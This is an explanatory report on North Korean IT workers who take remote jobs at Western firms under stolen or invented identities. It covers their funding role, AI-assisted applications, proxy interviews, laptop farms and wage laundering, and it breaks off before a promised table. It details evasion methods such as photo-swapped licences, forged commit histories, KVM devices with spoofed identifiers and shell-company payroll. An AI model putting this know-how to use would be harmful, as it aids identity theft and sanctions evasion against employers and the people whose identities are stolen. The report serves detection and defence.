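# North Korean Fake Remote IT Workers in Western Technology Firms, and Whether AI Developers Would Catch Them

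## What the scheme is and why North Korea runs it

North Korean IT workers are software developers and other technical staff who earn money for North Korean state bodies by taking remote jobs with foreign companies under false identities. Each works behind a persona, an invented professional identity with its own name, documents, work history and online accounts. The employer usually gets real work, but does not know that most of the salary goes to the North Korean government or that someone who answers to that government has a valid login to its systems. Facilitators lend identities, receive company laptops, appear in person when necessary, and transfer the wages. Some are in the employer's country, and others are in places such as China, Russia and Vietnam.

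The fullest public account of the workforce is *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). The MSMT is a group of eleven states, including the United States, South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom, that share information on North Korean sanctions evasion. The press sometimes mistakes it for a UN body. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, found in an analysis for the report that the workers spread from American employers to European ones during 2024 and that they targeted artificial intelligence, among other sectors.

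### The workers and the bodies that send them

North Korea selects its programmers young. The U.S. State Department, Treasury and FBI's *Guidance on the Democratic People's Republic of Korea Information Technology Workers* (2022) describes a competitive system that takes pupils from a few secondary schools into elite science courses. It puts the number of students of computing and communications at three leading universities at about 30,000. Further training follows at regional research centres and abroad. The work they sell is mostly ordinary and includes phone apps, websites, databases, online gambling, dating services and some AI applications.

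Few of the workers live near their employers. The MSMT estimated that in early 2025, 1,000 to 1,500 were in China, 150 to 300 in Russia, 20 to 40 in Laos, a few each in four African countries and an unknown number in Cambodia. Another 450 to 1,200 worked from North Korea. Russia's share may be growing, since the Russian companies the MSMT names planned to take on roughly 400 more, which would at least double the number there.

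The bodies that run these teams are, for the most part, the ones that build or sell the country's weapons. They operate through front companies, and the MSMT traced a good many of them:

| State body | Its main business | Front company | Where its teams have worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munitions Industry Department (313 General Bureau) | Weapons research and production | Yanbian Silverstar, Volasys Silver Star | China, Russia |
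| Ministry of Atomic Energy Industry | Day-to-day running of the nuclear weapons programme | Korea Mangyongdae Computer Technology Corporation | Shenyang and Dandong, China |
| Ministry of National Defence (Bureau 61) | Armed forces | Chinyong | Russia, Laos, China |
| Second Academy of Natural Sciences | Missile and other weapons research | Sangsin | Laos |
| Office 39 of the Workers' Party | Foreign currency for the leadership | Kyonghung | Dandong, China |

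The 313 General Bureau has the most such companies, and in 2022 the U.S. State Department, Treasury and FBI attributed most of the overseas workforce to it.

Each team has a manager, who finds the identity documents and payment accounts and is responsible for meeting the quota. According to the MSMT, the quota is at least $10,000 per worker per month, although one Chinyong manager in Russia set individual targets from $3,500 to $100,000. Ministry of State Security officers monitor some of the teams abroad to maintain ideological discipline and discourage defection. Team leaders also monitor workers. *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026) reports that, according to the US Treasury, a team leader named Kim Ki Hyok was responsible for monitoring workers in Russia and making sure they met their earnings targets.

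According to the MSMT, workers must pass about half of their income to the organisation that sent them, and the government, partners and superiors then take their cuts. The worker may keep as little as 5 to 10 percent of the gross, and some end up paying the others out of their own pocket. The 2022 guidance says the government withholds up to 90 percent of the wages of North Korean workers abroad in general. It also reports excessive hours, constant surveillance and little freedom of movement, and says some of the IT workers are probably victims of forced labour.

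### Why wages from abroad are worth so much

North Korea's currency is nearly worthless abroad, so the country has to pay for imports, including weapons parts, with the foreign currency it earns. Sanctions have cut off most of the legal ways to earn it. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counts ten sanctions resolutions that the UN Security Council adopted between October 2006 and December 2017 in response to nuclear tests and missile launches. The 2017 resolutions banned the country's main exports, such as coal, seafood and textiles.

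UN Security Council Resolution 2375 also bars states from giving North Koreans work permits unless a Council committee approves. Resolution 2397, adopted in December 2017, required every member state to send home all North Koreans earning income on its territory, and the officials who supervise them, by December 2019.

Remote work makes both rules easy to evade. A coal shipment needs a port and a building labourer needs a visa, but a developer in Shenyang needs an internet connection and an American company that believes it has hired an American. Enforcement then depends on the country where the developer is working. China repatriated groups of workers during 2024, but it still hosts more of the IT workers than any other country, and the MSMT says China gave no sign of acting on detailed information about four teams. The repatriation rule does not cover a worker in Pyongyang, because he is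 already in North Korea, although his earnings still breach the UN freeze on the assets of the bodies behind him. The MSMT sees this gap in the repatriation rule as one reason why North Korea is building up its home-based workforce, with extra internet capacity from Chinese and Russian telecommunications companies. However, workers at home depend more on facilitators, which makes their jobs easier to disrupt.

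IT work also brings in far more per person than other labour abroad. RFA's *100,000 North Koreans work abroad, earning US$500 million a year* cites estimates from the UN Panel of Experts, which monitored the sanctions until Russia vetoed its renewal in March 2024. The figures in the title come to about $5,000 per worker per year. The panel's figures for IT workers, $250 million to $600 million from about 4,000 people, come to between $62,500 and $150,000 each. *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker Threat*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that the state relied more on IT workers posing as legitimate employees because sanctions were squeezing its older sources of foreign currency.

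### From freelance contracts to salaried jobs

North Korean teams were selling software abroad long before governments warned employers about them. Developers from one front company, Chonsurim, freelanced for the same American software firm for eight years, until November 2024. The US Treasury sanctioned two IT companies in 2018, but the first general public advisory, the joint guidance quoted above, did not come until 16 May 2022.

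That guidance mainly describes freelancers who bid for projects on online platforms, often through other people's accounts, and preferred text chat to video. Its one hint of what came later is a warning about developers who ask for a laptop to be sent to an address that isn't on their identity documents.

After the pandemic began in 2020, many companies got used to hiring staff they had never met and mailing them a computer. A salaried remote job suits the North Korean state better than piecework because it pays every month, may last for years and comes with an account inside the company. By May 2024 the FBI was warning that people in the United States were receiving company laptops for the North Korean workers, setting up remote connections to the laptops and attending online interviews in the workers' place. A home or office where one of these facilitators keeps several of the laptops running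 is called a laptop farm.

Freelance work also continued, and in March 2026 the US Treasury announced sanctions against the leader of a freelance team in Boten, Laos, among others. Official warnings have multiplied too. The law firm Baker McKenzie traces them from 2022 to a joint alert by eleven governments on 31 July 2026.

### How much money it makes

In March 2024, the UN panel estimated that the scheme earned $250 million to $600 million a year. The MSMT put revenue for 2024 at $350 million to $800 million. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*, of 12 March 2026, gives the figure as "nearly $800 million in 2024".

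These figures do not show growth. The MSMT thought income was modestly lower in 2024 than in the year before. The Treasury's number looks very much like the top of the MSMT's range for 2024, though the Treasury does not explain where it came from. By August 2026, *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Welling, Shaheen and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's briefing for employers, was presenting the high end of one year's estimate, $800 million, as an annual income.

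One of two broad ways to estimate total earnings is to multiply the number of workers by their average earnings, but both inputs are weak. The UN panel's 2023 estimate was 3,000 to 10,000 workers abroad, while the MSMT's estimate for early 2025 is 1,000 to 2,000, which it calls conservative. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *N. Korea*, which summarizes the panel's 2024 findings, reports that overseas workers make $15,000 to $60,000 a month. The MSMT cites an average of $10,000, and 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) interprets the same MSMT report as saying that $3,500 to $10,000 is typical.

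The MSMT's headcount and revenue estimates are hard to reconcile. If each of the 1,450 to 3,200 workers it counts at home and abroad earned $10,000 a month, they would bring in $174 million to $384 million a year, which barely reaches the bottom of its revenue range. To reach $800 million, even the largest workforce would need to average more than $20,000 per worker a month. Perhaps there are more workers than the conservative count, or a few very high earners raise the total, or the total includes income other than wages. The MSMT attributes the revenue range to information from a participating state and shows no calculation.

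The other way is to add up payments that investigators can see. The MSMT did this for one team in Laos, whose accounts received more than $2.5 million between mid-2019 and mid-2024. SC Media's *North Korea's IT worker scheme funds Russia's war effort, report finds* (2026) reports that the security firm DTEX traced $1.97 million that passed through a single sanctioned defence company, Korea Ryonbong General Corporation, between December 2025 and February 2026. Leaked records from a North Korean payment server supported the findings. This evidence is much better, but it covers a small part of the total. At that rate, about $8 million a year would pass through Ryonbong, 1 percent of the Treasury's figure.

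The scheme therefore seems to earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year, though any more exact figure is doubtful. Only some of this money goes to weapons. According to the MSMT, the parent bodies also spend it on domestic construction and consumer goods, and DTEX likewise found that it supports a wider range of state activities.

In March 2026, the U.S. Treasury sanctioned six people and two companies, which freezes anything they own in the United States and bars Americans from dealing with them. One of the companies, Amnokgang, manages teams of IT workers abroad and buys military technology. The other belonged to a Vietnamese businessman who, the Treasury says, turned about $2.5 million into cryptocurrency for North Koreans in two years. Sokolin (2026) reported in *US sanctions 10 North Korean and Russian nationals* that a further round of sanctions in October 2026 named eight North Koreans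 and two Russians. The Treasury accuses both Russians of laundering money for Amnokgang.

### North Korea's denial

North Korea rejects the accusations. On 4 August 2026, days after the joint alert, state media carried a foreign ministry spokesperson's reply. BSS's *North Korea condemns US and allies' cyber threat warning* (2026) quotes the spokesperson as calling the alert "a stereotyped political accusation with a sinister purpose". The spokesperson also said it was illogical for the United States, with the world's biggest cyber force, to complain of cyber threats from others. The Straits Times' *North Korea says US-led cyber threat warnings are bid to smear its image* (2026) adds that the statement criticised the MSMT. Neither article reports the spokesperson answering the specific claims about companies, people and payments.

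Much of the MSMT's detail rests on intelligence that outsiders cannot check, from governments hostile to North Korea. The leaked payment records and the investigations by private firms do not have that weakness, and American prosecutors have had to put their evidence before courts.

### Moonlighters, fake recruiters and group names

Many remote employees secretly hold two or three full-time jobs, and North Korean IT workers often do too. The MSMT found one in Laos working for at least three American companies in June 2024. A manager may see the same signs in both groups, such as slow replies, missed meetings and a camera that stays off. An ordinary moonlighter, however, works under his own name and keeps his pay. He may be breaking his contract, but Welling and colleagues warn that an employer who pays a North Korean worker can face penalties under US sanctions law even without knowing the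 worker is North Korean.

In a separate North Korean operation, which security researchers call Contagious Interview, hackers pose as recruiters and send software developers a coding test with malware hidden in it. In the IT worker scheme, the North Koreans are the applicants and want to be hired.

The IT workers and North Korea's hackers do have some contact. The MSMT describes an office of the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the main foreign intelligence service, that does both freelance IT work and hacking, and it links some IT workers to cryptocurrency thefts. 38 North objects that the MSMT goes too far in treating the workers as part of the country's hacking forces. It cites the 2024 theft of $62.5 million from the online game Munchables, in which the suspected IT workers took the money but then struggled to move it. A trained hacking unit would probably not have had that trouble. The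 objection seems right about motive, because most of the workers are there for the salary. It is less reassuring about the risk of theft, since the Munchables thieves did get the money out of the game.

Names such as "Famous Chollima" and "Jasper Sleet" add to the confusion because each security company has its own system for naming clusters of activity. CrowdStrike calls North Korean groups Chollima, after a mythical winged horse, and Microsoft calls them Sleet. One hacking group in the MSMT's report is known as Andariel, Silent Chollima, Onyx Sleet and APT45.

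The labels also don't always cover the same people. Microsoft uses Jasper Sleet for the remote workers. Famous Chollima is broader. *North Korea accounts for almost half of all attacks against tech industry* (Collins, 2026) applies it to North Koreans drawing salaries at Western firms, while researchers at Cisco have used it for the fake recruiters' malware. A count of Famous Chollima "attacks" may therefore include both job applications and break-ins. "Lazarus Group", the most famous name, is used even more loosely in everyday language, but the MSMT reserves it for four hacking groups under a single research institute of the intelligence service.

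## From false identity to job offer

North Korean IT workers apply for jobs under names they have stolen from real people, invented, or borrowed from facilitators. Stolen and invented identities tend to fail different checks later.

### Getting an identity

Stolen identities are cheap. Members of one North Korean cell bought identity packages and ready-made accounts from brokers for $20 to $200 an item, according to *People, Process, Personas* by the investigations firm Nisos. Mascellino (2026) reported in *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* that Nisos had infiltrated the cell. The buyers tested some of their purchases, for instance by checking that the Social Security number was valid and looking the person up on a people-search site. They could then discard an identity with an obvious problem before any employer saw it.

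GitLab, which hosts software projects for developers, found the working files of several North Korean teams in private projects on its site and described them in February 2026. One operator ran at least 21 personas based on real people in five countries. For five of the eight American personas, the operator had put a new photograph on at least one stolen document without changing the other details. The same operator held personal data on almost 8,000 employees of a large American hospitality company, apparently exported from its personnel system.

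If an employer asks for identification, this applicant provides a driving licence with a real person's name and date of birth. Only the photograph is false, and it matches the face on the video call.

Synthetic identities take more work per name, but a team can automate most of it. GitLab found one group of developers that had produced at least 135. The group collected photographs from social media and image generators, merged faces into new portraits, put the portraits on forged passports and opened matching email and networking accounts. The invented people supposedly lived in eleven countries, most often Serbia, but also including Poland, the Philippines and Indonesia. That count of 135 comes from a copy of the group's database that someone uploaded by mistake in September 2024. The system was new then, and the group worked on it much harder over the following months, so the final number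 may be far higher.

The database also shows that the forgeries passed just over 40 percent of identity verification attempts. The group used its passports to seek verified status on professional networking sites, so this figure doesn't measure how often they would fool an employer, but it suggests that a "verified" badge on a profile is weak evidence of identity. When an attempt fails, the group loses one invented person. Some clients evidently accepted others, because the group got into at least 48 private codebases.

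One cell may keep both invented and real identities. *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (McKenzie, 2026) describes a shared workbook listing about 1,200 invented women, sorted by country and all with birth dates between 1995 and 1998. Somebody had filled in birthdays for hundreds of rows that did not yet have names. A separate sheet held the home addresses, identification numbers, bank details and credit scores of three real American women.

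When a worker borrows an identity, its owner can supply genuine documents. *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers*, a joint alert published by the FBI's internet crime centre (IC3) in July 2026, describes people in third countries who provide images of identity documents. The worker uses these images to register an account and then does the work himself.

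### Building the persona

To get an interview, the persona needs a name and a passport, but also an email address, a phone number, a work history, a LinkedIn profile and some code on GitHub, the site where many programmers show their work.

Okta, which sells login and identity-checking software, has described in detail two personas it calls JJ and EM. JJ's email address led to accounts on job boards, scheduling tools and coding sites, all of them for finding work. Okta found it typical for a persona to have accounts like these and no sign of a private life online. A recruiter is unlikely to notice what is missing, because recruiters look at the work-related accounts. EM's GitHub page showed thousands of contributions going back to 2011, but Okta traced the earliest real one to December 2024, so EM had forged most of the dates.

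JJ found a simpler method, which was to pass off someone else's genuine LinkedIn profile as his own. For most of two years he had told recruiters that he had no profile. In September 2025 he began to give them one with almost 200 connections and plausible endorsements. Its owner had until recently worked at the company it listed. The profile had no photograph, and JJ had changed his persona's name to match the owner's.

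Operatives in the cell that Nisos infiltrated vouched for one another through their personas, so a hiring manager who called a supposed former colleague might have reached another operative. They also set up a website for a fictitious company that could confirm false work histories, though Nisos never saw them use it. The cell McKenzie describes generated its work histories from a fixed AI prompt that included the rule "No U.S. companies", which made them hard for North American employers to check. McKenzie thinks this was deliberate. The cell used ChatGPT to create the rest of the biography, including the university, the home address and a timed five-minute introduction for interviews.

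Some workers prefer a few carefully made personas to hundreds of disposable ones. One in Moscow, whose files GitLab also found, started as a freelancer and began looking for full-time jobs in 2025. He photographed himself and used AI services to turn the pictures into professional portraits. According to his notes, a small American technology agency hired him in mid-2025, and he then did contract work for five other organisations.

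### Applying in bulk

Nisos counted at least 166,893 applications from the cell's 22 operatives between December 2024 and September 2025. That is about 7,600 each, or nearly 28 a day, counting weekends. Team leads decided which jobs to pursue, and CV generators tailored CVs to each advertisement. The cell avoided cybersecurity jobs, where colleagues might have detected them.

The employer sees one CV that fits the job unusually well, without knowing that there are thousands of others or that the operative behind it may be running up to four personas.

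AI makes this volume possible. According to Microsoft's *Jasper Sleet*, the workers have used it since 2024 to increase the scale and sophistication of their operations. OpenAI published its first case study of a suspected scheme in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025). The users were manually creating personas with ChatGPT, often Americans with invented jobs at prominent companies. By June, according to OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025), they were trying to generate CVs automatically from job descriptions and persona profiles, and to build tools for tracking the applications. OpenAI could not determine these users' locations or nationalities, but connected them with North Korea because they behaved like the workers in earlier public reports.

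Okta's *How AI services power the DPRK’s IT contracting scams* reports that facilitators also signed in to recruitment platforms meant for employers and to tools that score a CV against automated screening software. Okta could see only the logins, so its explanation is partly guesswork. It thinks facilitators could advertise fake jobs, read the CVs that honest applicants sent in, and learn what scores well with the screening software.

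Even so, most applications fail. Nisos counted 76 offers, or one for every 2,200 applications. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Using AI to Answer Interview Questions and Alter Faces*, the Wall Street Journal followed an operation for a year and found nine offers from 1,000 applications, about twenty times the success rate Nisos found. That operation may have chosen its targets more carefully, or the two counts may define an application differently. Either way, a high failure rate matters little when an application takes almost no effort, and the 76 offers still averaged about three and a half per operative in roughly nine months.

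### Past the recruiter

A recruiter who likes the CV may look at the profile, ring the applicant and ask about their right to work. EM claimed to be a US citizen and had very realistic documents. He gave out two internet phone numbers, which someone could answer from anywhere. The caller ID for one showed a town that didn't fit his biography, but a recruiter could easily miss that during a busy week of calls.

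Some workers avoid the end employer's recruiters by going through a company that supplies staff. Okta found that many sought temporary contracts with firms that hire out developers, and it suspects that these firms check short-term staff less rigorously than their clients check direct hires. The cell McKenzie describes allegedly placed its people through an American staffing agency whose chief executive, in McKenzie's judgement, was the cell's facilitator. In such a case, the client deals with an American supplier and may do no recruiting of its own.

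The largest public count of these workers' job interviews comes from Okta. *North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech* (Conant and Tilley, 2025) links over 130 identities used by workers and facilitators to more than 6,500 first interviews at over 5,000 companies up to mid-2025. It estimates that at most 10 percent of those interviews led to a further one.

| Stage | Whole sample | Average per identity |
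|---|---|---|
| First interviews | About 6,500 | About 50 |
| Candidacies that went further | At most about 650 | At most about 5 |

Individual identities varied widely around these averages. According to Okta's later account of JJ and EM, the most successful actors scheduled hundreds of interviews each, so a typical identity probably had fewer than 50. It also gives the number of companies as 500, which looks like a slip, since the original study gives 5,000 throughout.

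There are bigger reasons for caution. Conant and Tilley withhold part of their method to avoid alerting the people they are watching, so outsiders cannot repeat the count. They identify North Koreans from technical signs, behaviour and employers' reports, and admit that ordinary moonlighters look similar on the surface. They describe the 130 identities as a small sample of the total and think it leans towards American companies. They are more confident about the first interviews than about what happened afterwards. Okta also sells identity verification, so it has a commercial interest in the problem looking large.

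The study is still good evidence that the workers apply almost anywhere. Half of the organisations were outside the technology sector and 27 percent were outside the United States. Most of the jobs were in software, including a growing number at AI companies, but some were in bookkeeping or payment processing. The 10 percent figure is harder to use because it is an upper limit on the rate of second interviews, not a hiring rate, and honest applicants fail most of their interviews too.

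### Who is on the call

Some cells have proxies who attend interviews in place of the people who will write the code.

McKenzie persuaded members of a cell to send invitations to its two Slack workspaces, and gives the closest view of this arrangement. The cell divides its people into callers, chosen for their spoken English, and developers. McKenzie followed a new caller, who went by Jasmine, through her first three weeks. She had no technical skills and had never had a job interview. Within days she had a persona, a quota of accounts to build and an interview with a client's chief executive. She introduced herself to one colleague as "a new female dev" and later corrected herself. Developers already under contract to the same client did the technical work.

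This is one investigator's account, based on the cell's internal messages and an interview with Jasmine. McKenzie withholds some details others would need to check it. The setting is at least plausible, since a member list shows nine active operatives in Shenyang and Dalian, and the MSMT had separately found a North Korean company's teams in Shenyang.

Other investigators have seen similar handovers. Okta thinks the most prolific interviewees it identified are probably "interview brokers", who win jobs and pass them to colleagues. Axios reports several cases in which hiring managers realised weeks later that the new employee looked or behaved differently from the person they had interviewed, though such reports can include only the handovers that somebody noticed. GitLab found the records of a cell manager in Beijing, who kept samples of each persona's writing and notes on the temperament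 of the facilitator behind it, so that one worker could take over from another without a change of tone.

The work can be split in other ways. Nisos found three arrangements in one cell:

- An American facilitator was the visible employee and an operative did the work, probably for half the pay each.
- An operative did both.
- An operative was the visible employee and passed the work to an outsider.

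The applicant may be an accomplice from another country. Flare's *Code Names, Fake Personas, and Iranian Recruits* (2026) quotes a recruiter who asks whether a candidate from a sanctioned country is "comfortable working under someone else's identity". The security firm believes that North Koreans are deliberately hiring people from Iran, Syria and Saudi Arabia. According to SC Media's *North Korea recruits Iranian workers for IT job fraud*, facilitators looked for Iranians on LinkedIn and coached them for interviews. OpenAI found signs that operators in Africa, perhaps contractors to the core group, posed as applicants. An interviewer who listens for a Korean accent could therefore miss an accomplice.

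Preparation and live help get candidates through much of the rest of the hiring process. Okta saw facilitators sign in to services that stage mock interviews by webcam and critique the candidate's answers, lighting and manner. Recorded Future's *PurpleDelta's Fraudulent Employment Operations* describes how operators in real interviews recorded the screen, ran the interviewer's questions through transcription software and a chatbot, and often repeated ChatGPT's replies word for word. The employer hears a competent answer and can't see the text on the candidate's screen, though a pause before every reply might reveal the help.

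Altered faces are easier to document in still pictures than in live video. EM's profile photographs didn't match one another or his identity document, and Okta judged several of them to be AI-generated. Okta's researchers wrote in April 2025 that interviewers had recorded suspected North Korean personas using real-time deepfakes, which change the face on screen as the person speaks. OpenAI's users had looked into tools for feeding other video into a call, and IC3 tells employers to watch for video that looks manipulated. It is unclear how often applicants manipulate live video, and a cell with a good proxy interviewer has little need to do so.

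Meeting the candidate doesn't fully solve the problem either. The governments behind the July 2026 alert warn that workers increasingly use proxies to make contact in person and win the employer's trust. A meeting proves only that someone could attend, so the employer learns more if it can confirm that the same person later does the job.

### Why the background check comes back clean

If the company makes an offer subject to a background check, the new hire fills in a form with a name, a date of birth and a Social Security number. A screening company then searches for criminal convictions, past addresses and previous jobs under those details. If the identity is stolen, the results can be accurate because they describe a real person, who has no convictions and may even have worked where the CV says. The report does not show whether that person is the one who filled in the form.

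Identity verification is a separate check meant to make that connection. Its value depends on what the employer compares, because a face on a screen will match a photograph the applicant supplied if the applicant has altered it to match. The cell that Nisos studied changed the pictures on driving licences to match whoever would attend the interview or drug test, so even a test that required a physical visit might not expose the fraud.

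Calling a past employer has the same weakness. If a company asks whether someone with JJ's name held the job on his LinkedIn profile, the employer can truthfully say yes. Okta points out that such a call will not reveal the fraud, because the applicant shares only a name with the person who held the job. The trick works less well for someone like EM, who used a real man's name but gave a very different history of homes and jobs.

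Synthetic identities have the opposite problem, since there is no real record for the search to find.

| Check | Stolen identity | Synthetic identity |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal and address records | A real person's record, often clean | Nothing, or details that don't fit together |
| Call to a past employer | A genuine yes, if the worker copied the real person's career | A yes only from an accomplice |
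| Identity document | Real details with a false photograph | Forged throughout |
| Contact with the real person by an independent route | Exposes the fraud | Nobody to contact |

If an applicant claims to have grown up in Ohio, an American employer should worry when a search for him finds nothing. The same result means much less if he claims to be from Serbia and to have worked only for companies abroad, because the employer may not know what a normal Serbian record looks like or where to find one. This may be why the synthetic identities GitLab described came from Eastern Europe and Southeast Asia, while the operator with the stolen documents put so much effort into American identities.

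Sometimes fake applicants get hired because nobody looks them up. Okta learned that EM had got a job when his new employer welcomed him on LinkedIn, with a photograph that was even more obviously AI-generated than his others. Okta thought a quick web search would have exposed the false identity.

After the offer, the new hire completes the paperwork. According to Axios, they often cite a last-minute move or a family emergency and ask the company to send the work laptop to a different address.

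### Doing the job with AI

The new employee then has to produce work, and AI may matter more here than in the interview. Anthropic (2025) studied the accounts of North Korean IT workers who used its model Claude. About 80 percent of the use was consistent with already having a job. Building the visible parts of websites and apps made up 61 percent of the activity, general programming 26 percent, interview preparation 10 percent and server-side work 3 percent. The users also asked for help with everyday office life. Anthropic's simulated examples include questions about how to use Outlook and what a colleague meant by a cheerful message about a picnic.

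Anthropic concluded that these workers could not write code, fix bugs or communicate professionally without Claude. If so, North Korea no longer has to train programmers for years before sending them out, and the number of elite graduates no longer limits the scheme.

The conclusion goes a little further than the evidence. Anthropic sees what people ask Claude, and people mostly ask about things they find difficult. Workers who need no help won't appear in its data, and someone who asks Claude to debug code might have been able to do it alone, more slowly. Anthropic may also see only part of a worker's AI use. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people who misuse AI may use different models at different points in their work. The governments behind the July 2026 alert still describe the workers as often highly skilled, and the team that automated 135 identities could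 clearly program. The workforce is probably mixed, with AI making the weaker members employable. One developer in McKenzie's cell, for example, was billing for work on a login product while telling his colleagues that he had no experience with it.

AI also helps with language. Recorded Future found workers using Google Translate to prepare excuses for wanting to use their own devices and bank accounts. In a case unrelated to the IT workers, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a China-based operator who spoke no Arabic but ran a covert recruitment campaign in Syrian dialect, with Claude translating replies as they arrived. Written English is easier for AI than Syrian dialect, so clumsy phrasing is becoming a less reliable sign of a fake worker.

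In its study of AI services, Okta also found tools that show the calls, chats and emails of many personas in a single window, which makes it easier to hold several jobs at once. Okta argues that even a job lasting a few weeks can pay if a team repeats the process often enough.

The little evidence on earnings doesn't show the rise that all this should have brought. The Beijing cell in GitLab's files, which did freelance and contract work, recorded $1.64 million between early 2022 and the third quarter of 2025, against a target of $1.88 million. Its best months were in the first half of 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and its worst quarter was the last on record. GitLab suspects that employers had become more wary.

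## Laptop farms, facilitators and the route of the wages

A company that hires a remote worker usually sends a laptop and expects all the work to be done on it. The laptop goes to an American address, but the North Korean IT worker who has to use it is in China, Russia or Pyongyang. Facilitators give him access to it and later move his wages out of the United States. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), a public notice of 13 October, gives the most detailed recent description of what they do.

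### One laptop's journey

Between July 2022 and August 2023, several American companies employed a man they knew as "Andrew M.", who seemed to live in Nashville, Tennessee. Andrew M. was a real American, but conspirators had stolen his identity, and the person doing the work was in China. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* (May 2026) describes what happened to the laptops.

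The companies addressed the laptops to Andrew M. and shipped them to a facilitator's home. An employer's records then contain a name, a street address and a delivery confirmation. These are accurate, since a parcel for Andrew M. did reach that house, but the employer doesn't know who lives there. In July 2025 the FBI advised companies to ship equipment only to the address on the employee's identity documents, and to ask for more paperwork if the employee wanted it sent elsewhere. This is a problem for a worker with a stolen identity who has changed only the photograph on a driving licence, because the licence still gives the real owner's address. Nisos sent a rigged laptop to an applicant it already knew was fake. Mascellino reports that the delivery address matched neither the applicant's CV nor the real Florida resident whose identity he was using.

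In Nashville, the facilitator logged on to each laptop and installed remote desktop software without the company's permission, so that the worker in China could control it. The company's systems would have recorded a login with the correct password, from a company laptop on an ordinary home internet connection in the right city.

The connection looks American because the laptop is in America. Every internet connection has an IP address, a number that a company can use to look up the internet provider and the rough location. The worker in China sends his keystrokes to the laptop in Nashville, and the laptop opens the company's email and files. The company's servers log the IP address of the Nashville house, but not the link between China and Nashville. A VPN, which passes a user's traffic through a server somewhere else, gives weaker cover because companies can recognise the addresses of many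 commercial VPN services.

Some facilitators send laptops abroad. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* describes one whose shipments included several to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. A worker who has the laptop with him doesn't need anyone else to keep it running, but he has to disguise its location himself. The woman also kept many laptops at home, with notes on the company and identity linked to each. Agents seized more than 90 when they searched the house in October 2023.

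Laptop farms seem to have become smaller since then. In October 2024, agents investigating a network run from New Jersey found more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices at eight locations, about nine at each. According to the Justice Department's *Operation Lonestar Roundup dismantles North Korean IT worker network* (2026), the FBI searched more than 40 homes in Texas in September 2026 and seized 187 laptops and KVM devices, fewer than five per home. Three sets of searches are a small sample, and Nisos saw about 40 devices on the network at the farm it found in 2025. However, the FBI reports the same shift and says that workers who spread their laptops over more houses lose fewer jobs when one house stops operating.

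### Remote-control software and KVM devices

IT departments routinely use remote desktop programs such as TeamViewer and AnyDesk to repair staff computers from a distance. The program shows the operator the laptop's screen and sends the operator's keystrokes and mouse movements to the laptop. Because it runs on the employer's machine, it leaves traces there, including the installed program, a running process and a connection to an outside server. A company that monitors its laptops can log these traces, and one that controls what staff may install can block the program. The traces are weaker evidence of a fake worker if the company's IT department uses the same software.

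A KVM device does the same job from outside the laptop. One cable takes the picture that the laptop would send to an external monitor, and another plugs in where a keyboard and mouse would go. The device sends the picture to the worker over its own internet connection and receives his keystrokes, which the laptop registers as input from an ordinary keyboard. The facilitator doesn't need to install anything on the laptop, so a search for remote desktop programs finds nothing, and the device's traffic goes through the home router without passing through the laptop. Mascellino notes that the hardware Nisos found lets an operator control a laptop even before it has started up, and that corporate security teams have trouble spotting it.

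KVM devices can still leave some evidence. A laptop usually records the make and model of devices plugged into it, so an odd keyboard or monitor may show up in the log. But that information comes from the device itself and may be false. Otto (2026), in *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*, reports CrowdStrike's finding that since May the workers have changed the identifiers on a video capture card to make it look like a webcam. A capture card feeds video from another source into a computer, so this probably allowed someone elsewhere to appear on the laptop's video calls. The workers also reused the same disguised device in several jobs, which a security company with many customers is well placed to notice.

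The FBI has seen workers buy a separate laptop and use it to control the company's one. It also says that most workers must record their screens so that their superiors can check their daily work. The recording is made on the worker's own computer, so anything he opens, such as source code or customer records, ends up in a video that North Koreans keep, without a file transfer appearing in the company's logs. For this reason the FBI says the workers almost always take data, even those who only want the salary.

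### How the wages reach North Korea

The employer normally pays into an American bank account. In the Arizona case the wages went by direct deposit into the facilitator's own accounts, and she also forged payroll cheques in the stolen names. She then passed the money on. This method is simple, but an employer can notice that the account isn't in the employee's name.

A bank account in the stolen name avoids a mismatch with the name the worker was hired under. Nisos found that wages passed through American accounts opened under stolen identities. In an indictment the Justice Department announced in October 2026, prosecutors allege that an Ohio man, whom they have not charged, moved more than $320,000 through accounts in false names. They also allege that he ran a shell company that was part of the scheme, according to *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026).

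A shell company removes the need for a matching name. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, from April 2026, describes how the leaders of the New Jersey network set up companies such as Hopana Tech and Independent Lab. The companies had no employees and did no business, but they made the workers look like the staff of American contractors. Their accounts received millions of dollars, much of which went to conspirators overseas. A client that pays such a contractor sees an invoice from an American company and may never learn where the developer banks.

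The tax records look normal too. The Nashville employers paid more than $250,000, and most or all of it was reported to the tax and social security authorities as Andrew M.'s income, so he had earnings on file that he had never received. In the October indictment, prosecutors allege false employment records in the names of more than 25 people.

The money from Nashville went partly to the facilitator and partly to accounts outside the United States, some linked to North Korean and Chinese individuals. Brokers can convert money from such accounts into cryptocurrency, as the Treasury says the sanctioned Vietnamese businessman did. Some workers avoid bank payroll from the start. IC3 says they may ask to be paid in cryptocurrency or through a money transfer service, or may name a third party's bank account and pay its owner a fee.

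The facilitators keep little of the money. The figures below come from the Justice Department and the IRS, except for the Arizona woman's fees, which Fortune (2025) reported.

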